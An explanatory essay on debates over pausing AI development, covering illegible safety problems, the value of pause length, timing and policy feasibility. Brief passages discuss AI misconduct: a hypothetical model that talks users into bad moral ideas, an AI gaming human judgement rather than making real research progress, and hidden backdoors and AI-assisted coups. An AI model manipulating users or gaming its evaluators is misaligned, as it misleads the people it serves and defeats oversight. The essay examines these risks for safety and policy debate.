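Suppose a company's leaders will release a powerful model once they have solved every problem they know about. They know it helps users make biological weapons, which will take four years to fix. The model also gradually talks users into bad moral ideas, which will take six years to fix, but the leaders don't know this. Some extra researchers have to choose what to do.

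| What the extra researchers do | Weapons problem solved | Persuasion problem solved | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 4, two years too early |
| Speed up the weapons work | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 2, four years too early |
| Speed up the persuasion work | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 4, safe if the company adopts the solution |
| Explain the persuasion problem to the leaders | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 6, with both solved |

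The best choice can change. Once the leaders understand the persuasion problem, it is legible. If a third problem is still hidden, hurrying to solve the persuasion problem could then bring release forward again. Dai advises organisations to watch for this and change direction when it happens.

The table holds only if leaders wait, and several commenters doubted that they would. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If the company in the example will release its model in year 3 regardless, speeding up the weapons work leaves the model with one problem instead of two, and explaining the persuasion problem achieves nothing. Dai replied that the argument can be restated to cover only problems that are likely to delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but it may then apply to few problems.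 Another commenter expected Carlsmith to work on specifying how Anthropic's model should behave, and doubted that Anthropic would delay a model because the specification was poor. If so, Carlsmith's work would improve the model without bringing its release forward, and Dai would have no reason to regret the work.

Others thought illegible problems would become legible without much help. One commenter, who mostly sided with Dai, suggested that this was the main disagreement between Dai and researchers who study current models. Those researchers may expect dangers to become obvious to everyone as AI grows more capable, as reported cases of chatbot-induced delusions already have. If so, it makes sense to prepare solutions for when leaders want them. Dai doubts that the philosophical problems will ever become obvious this way. The reasons for expecting AI to learn philosophy late also apply here,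 because no failed test would reveal the mistake.

Dai anticipated an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. As Dai restates it, solving some legible problems is a step towards solving illegible ones, so researchers must learn to align today's models before they can align much more powerful ones. Suppose work on the persuasion problem can't start until the weapons problem is solved, and then takes two years. Speeding up the weapons work so that it finishes in year 2 brings the persuasion solution forward to year 4, but it also brings release forward to year 2, so the model still comes out two years before the persuasion problem is solved. In this case, speeding up the weapons work does no harm but also brings no benefit, unless it also makes the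 persuasion problem quicker to solve or easier for leaders to see. Dai responded to the objection by questioning how strong the dependence is, and by asking whether Christiano should aim at problems even less legible than aligning powerful models.

John Wentworth was suspicious of any argument against doing something good because others will respond badly. The standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good". Dai pointed out that many people in AI safety already use the same reasoning against making AI more capable. Wentworth answered that capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous, whatever others do. But as Dai replied, even a very capable AI does harm only if someone releases it too soon or fails to secure it. The argument's form is therefore no reason to reject it, but the form also doesn't show that any particular piece of safety work speeds up release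 enough to outweigh its benefits. Wentworth worried more that work on legible problems makes the illegible ones worse, with training on human feedback as the main example.

The post gave no examples of illegible problems. Dai explained that readers would probably fail to understand an example or dismiss it as unreal. One critic feared that the argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems into fruitless speculation, since leaders may be ignoring some problems for good reason. Dai responded on 9 November with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems Dai had tried to explain over the years. Besides the human safety problems, it includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, and the risk that AIs that coordinate very well will concentrate wealth and power. Readers can use the list to judge the problems one at a time, though most of the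 links lead to Dai's own posts and comments.

Writing the list left Dai somewhat hopeless about explaining all these problems to the people who matter. One source of hope was that future AI advisers might understand them, but those advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and Dai doubts they will be. Dai thought it might work better to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, so they shouldn't judge an AI only by the problems they know about. Decision-makers could accept this without understanding every item on the list, but they would have no way to tell when they had waited long enough, because there could always be another unnoticed problem. Dai would stop AI development first, since that changes the world least and so is least likely to have unforeseen consequences, and then have people search patiently until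 they seem to have found all the most important considerations.

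## How long should a pause last, and when should it start?

Dai's figure of several decades comes from three risks on MacAskill's list. In the comment of 11 October 2025, Dai gave a different reason for each. People may need to understand consciousness, a notoriously hard problem, before they can know how to treat AI systems. Defending people against AI persuasion may require a solution to metaphilosophy, and Dai guessed from the pace of comparable fields, such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, that this would take at least several decades. The concentration of power may follow from the economics of advanced AI and have no good solution. Dai therefore feared that a movement built on quicker solutions would hinder a pause.

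A pause helps least with the concentration of power. If that problem has no solution, more time only delays the harm, and the pause itself could concentrate power further. Carlsmith, writing for himself and not for Anthropic, warned in the March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that many schemes for restraining AI internationally tend to concentrate power, because some authority has to enforce them.

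### MacAskill's case for short pauses

MacAskill replied that he did not see why Dai asked whether a risk could be "solved" or made acceptable, rather than how much good each extra stretch of time would do. He was thinking of a *software-only intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. He thought the value of lengthening that period grows no faster than the logarithm of its length.

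If the value of a pause grows with the logarithm of its length, each doubling adds the same value. Extending a pause from 6 months to 1 year then adds as much as extending it from 10 years to 20, and is far easier to achieve. Such returns are *concave*, meaning that each added year is worth less than the one before. MacAskill suspected that Dai was assuming *convex* returns, where each added year is worth more than the one before.

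He thought the true curve flattened even faster than a logarithm, because more time adds nothing once people have completely solved a problem. A short pause would also keep the world from being taken by surprise, and might be enough to reach what he calls *viatopia*, a society well placed to move towards a very good future.

MacAskill also mentioned in passing that nobody knows how hard these problems are, which may be his best argument. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from a month to a century to solve, and the solution is equally likely to arrive in each doubling of elapsed time, such as between months 1 and 2 or between years 10 and 20. The chance of having solved it then grows logarithmically with time.

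He listed ways to make progress without any delay. Developers could train AIs to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and governments could make sure important decision-makers listened to the results. To make an AI-assisted coup harder, countries could agree that AIs must obey the law, and auditors could check models for hidden backdoors. Dai answered that training AIs to work on these problems could backfire badly, because an AI may find it easier to game human judgement, the only test available, than to make real progress. He also asked what would happen if leaders could not, or should not, trust the results.

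### Dai's case for long pauses

On 20 October, Dai wrote that the opening comment did not depend on the shape of the curve, but gave three reasons to think the curve might be convex.

The most mathematical reason is that a near-optimal future may require people to solve several problems, all correctly. Dai compared the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with f⁴. Dai gave no units, but x can stand for years of pause and f for the chance of solving one problem in that time. The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four such problems, the chance of solving them all is f⁴.

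| Years of pause | Chance of solving one problem (f) | Chance of solving all four (f⁴) | Gain in f⁴ over the last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.063 | |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.254 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.586 | 0.270 |
| 30 | 0.938 | 0.772 | 0.186 |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the decade before. With four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first, because the early years mostly bring partial success, and solving only three of the four problems has no value. The curve is convex only until x = 10, after which each added year is worth less than the one before.

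More problems make the convex stretch longer. It lasts twenty years with eight problems and thirty with sixteen, but with only two it has ended before the pause begins. However many problems there are, it ends by the time the chance of solving all of them reaches about 37%. Dai allowed for this when he wrote that the need to solve several problems could make the curve convex "or at least less concave".

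The example also counters one of MacAskill's arguments. An upper limit on what people can achieve forces the curve to flatten eventually, but f⁴ has such a limit and still bends upwards for the first ten years.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- **The problems are independent.** If one breakthrough would solve all four, the chance of complete success is f, which is concave throughout. Dai's own view points partly this way, since he expects progress in metaphilosophy to help with many other questions.
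- **They are equally hard.** If three are easy and one is hard, the curve soon follows the hard one alone and loses its convex stretch.
- **Partial success is worth nothing.** If each solved problem is worth a quarter of the total, the expected value is again f. A world that treats conscious AIs well but has let a few people seize power is surely better than one that has done neither, so some credit seems right. Dai's assumption fits better if one unsolved problem can ruin everything else.

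The value of a longer pause depends less on whether the curve is concave or convex than on how quickly the problems can be solved. On Dai's f⁴, extending a pause from 6 months to 1 year raises the chance of solving all four problems from 7.1% to 8.1%, while extending it from 10 years to 20 raises the chance by 27 percentage points, about 28 times as much. Even on f, which is concave everywhere, the extra decade adds far more than the extra six months. But if the chance of failing at each problem halves every month instead of every ten years, the extra six months raise the chance of solving all four from 97% to almost 100%, and the extra decade adds practically nothing.

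MacAskill was thinking in months, with AIs doing much of the research, while Dai was thinking in years, because people may have to do most of it. They could therefore disagree about whether a year is a long time even if they agreed on the shape of the curve.

Dai also counts on successive groups of enhanced humans joining the work. Children conceived in the first year of a pause would start research about twenty-five years later, so a fifteen-year pause would end before any of them could help. Their arrival makes the returns to a pause convex over a much longer period than in the four-problem example, provided they work on these problems and not on building AI faster.

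The last reason is that humanity may at some point have made enough progress, intellectual or otherwise, to make a near-optimal decision about AI, such as pausing until the risk is acceptable. The final bit of effort needed to reach that threshold would be enormously valuable. Nobody knows where the threshold is, and if it is close, a short pause might be enough to cross it. People could then choose a longer pause, so this reason supports MacAskill's short pause as well as Dai's long one.

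### Now or at human level?

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposed a pause when AI roughly matches human ability. Technical benchmarks would define this threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm it. When AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and hold an international convention. He wanted the threshold to come before catastrophic risk but late enough for advanced AI to help with the deliberations.

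In 2026, Dai questioned when a pause should start, in a forum discussion of *Better Futures*, a Forethought essay series on improving the future beyond mere survival. In the series, MacAskill had estimated that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5–10% of its potential value. Dai was surprised that, given this pessimism, MacAskill did not want to pause immediately. He argued that many chances to improve the future arise early in the transition to advanced AI, when few people are working on them, and that the world permanently loses those chances by continuing without a pause.

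Dai suggested that people could use an immediate pause to work on metaphilosophy, or on making AIs better at philosophy. They could press companies to consider building AIs that are unsure what is right and want to do whatever turns out to be good, and look for ways to make such AIs safe for humans. They could also spread the idea that survival alone is not enough, so that more people would be working on these problems when development resumed.

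Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, guessed that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI was capable enough to help significantly, and said he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thought the world had "limited chips to spend on pausing", because less responsible developers may catch up while others wait. He stressed that his views were tentative, and he supported efforts to bring a pause closer.

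If Davidson's factor of ten is right, a two-year pause when AI reaches human level does as much good as a twenty-year pause now, which is roughly what Dai asks for. But the factor has to hold for philosophy and strategy, which Dai expects AI to learn late. Davidson replied that AI systems had been fairly good at both so far. He also expected AI to speed up philosophy more than science, though he accepted that an AI unable to do philosophy properly would not speed it up at all.

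Dai also asked why there could be only one pause. A first pause would create institutions and a precedent, which would make a second more likely. If the first lasted until people knew how to build aligned AIs that were competent at philosophy and strategy, it would also make the second more useful, because better AIs would be available to help. Dai granted that the best timing is unclear if the world has the willpower for only one short pause.

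Carlsmith's essay offers some support for the argument from precedent. It describes two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. For one of them, the risk of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% in the long run if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, but one that expects restraint may well do better by holding back. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If both sides had already kept one pause, restraint would be easier to expect, but if one side had broken it, restraint would be harder to expect.

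Davidson thought an early pause could also backfire by making people less willing to pause again if they believed nothing useful had come of it. He believed that pausing just after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Nobody can test that, but it is a fair warning that an early pause needs a programme of work. He also suggested that a slowdown might be better than a complete stop of the same total length, because developers could deal with alignment problems as they appeared.

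Most of this debate concerns when a pause would do the most good, but in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) considers when a pause would be feasible. Dickens counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such an AI would be worth so much money that companies and their lobbyists would fight any attempt to stop. It would also speed up both capabilities and safety research, but probably capabilities research more, because progress there is easier to measure. If someone in a garage could do work that once took a team of PhDs, enforcers would struggle to catch secret projects. Human-level AI might also transform society beyond recognition, so plans made beforehand might no longer work.

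The argument about secret research is the most damaging to Davidson's position, because the ability that would make a later pause more productive would also make it harder to enforce. But Dickens makes the serious counterargument that the public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, their anger might create enough political will to outweigh the money at stake. Dickens adds that by the time governments are ready to act, pausing "as soon as possible" may mean pausing "at human level" anyway.

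### When would the pause end?

Dai has given several different answers.

| Condition for ending the pause | When Dai gave it | What people would need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans have grown up and become researchers | 2011 | Records of who they are and what they work on |
| The overall risk from AI is acceptable | October 2025 | An agreed estimate of the risk and an agreed limit |
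| People can build aligned AIs that are competent at philosophy and strategy | 2026, for a first pause | A test of philosophical competence |
| Humans have corrected their own flaws | July 2026 | A way to tell when humans are safe |

The first three could fit together, since enhanced researchers could learn to build competent AIs and so lower the risk. The last would require much more. Dai (2026) complained in *The Long (Self-)Correction* on 24 July 2026 that the phrase "AI pause" leaves open "until when, and for what purpose?" People usually suppose the purpose is to make later AIs safe. Dai thinks the deeper problem is that humans are not safe, and so cannot be trusted to build powerful AIs, oversee them or supply the values they are aligned to.

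Dai's list of human flaws includes having no workable moral framework, being bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realising it, being easy to manipulate, and caring a great deal about status but rarely discussing it. He chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or intelligence enhancement. By that standard, neither enhanced humans nor competent AIs would be enough to end the pause. He thinks people have, somewhat mysteriously, made progress on these flaws over a very long time, and his main hope is that they may continue to if nobody gains the power to stop them for good. He accepts that this process may fail.

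Toby Ord replied that this was almost exactly how Ord saw the *Long Reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself safe from immediate catastrophe, works out what future it wants before making irreversible choices. Ord meant it to come before superintelligence and thought it should ideally last thousands of years, and millions at most, because a longer delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future. In the meantime, Ord would allow new technology but hold back radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people could judge the risks. The two differ mainly over what should come first. Ord would deal with the current dangers and then think things through, while Dai believes that humanity cannot be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people may lock in a mistake or stop too soon.

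Another commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and called that a non-starter. This is a serious problem for a policy, because a government that asks its citizens to give up the benefits of AI must be able to tell them what they are waiting for. A different commenter defended an ordinary pause against Dai's complaint, arguing that people disagree about how to make AI safe, but nearly all their plans need time, so they can agree to a pause without first agreeing on how to use it.

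Even a very capable AI might not shorten the wait by much. Stefan Torges writes in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026) that "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If the flaws Dai describes are more a matter of character and culture than of knowledge, Davidson's factor of ten does not apply to them.

### If no pause comes

Will Aldred asked about plan B, and specifically what AIs should work on if someone had a billion dollars to spend on their labour at the critical time. Dai said it would depend on what the AIs were good at, but that strategic competence might matter even more than philosophical competence. He meant strategy at the highest level, which he expected companies to neglect in favour of the kind needed for concrete tasks. Someone with an AI that was good at high-level strategy could start by asking it which questions to ask and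 what else to do with the money.

The fallback has the same difficulty as the problems it is meant to get around. Dai expects AI to be late in learning strategy as well as philosophy, and people cannot easily check strategic advice before acting on it. Dai acknowledged the problem of trust, and added that leaders and the public might not think to ask such questions or believe the answers. Dai suggested that a strategically competent AI could help with that too. But winning over doubtful leaders takes the same persuasive skill that Dai worries about in AI, so the plan is safe only if someone has already established that the advice is good.

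### Feasibility in late 2026

Some AI lab leaders now talk about slowing down. The EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page lists *We Must Pace The Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, which a member posted to the forum in September 2026. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back and that OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, but these statements don't commit either company to slowing down.

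Competition with China may be less of an obstacle to a short slowdown than people often assume. In an October piece for Forethought, Avi Parrack argued that the United States could slow down briefly and stay ahead, because its real advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a lead of a few months. That advantage could survive a slowdown of a year or two, but over several decades a rival would have time to build its own chips.

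The proposal in Congress closest to Dai's is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three other major proposals, none yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

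Those 18 months are longer than MacAskill's one-month pause but much shorter than the pause Dai wants. A twenty-year pause written into American law would have to survive ten House elections and five presidential elections, and other countries would have to keep to it for just as long.
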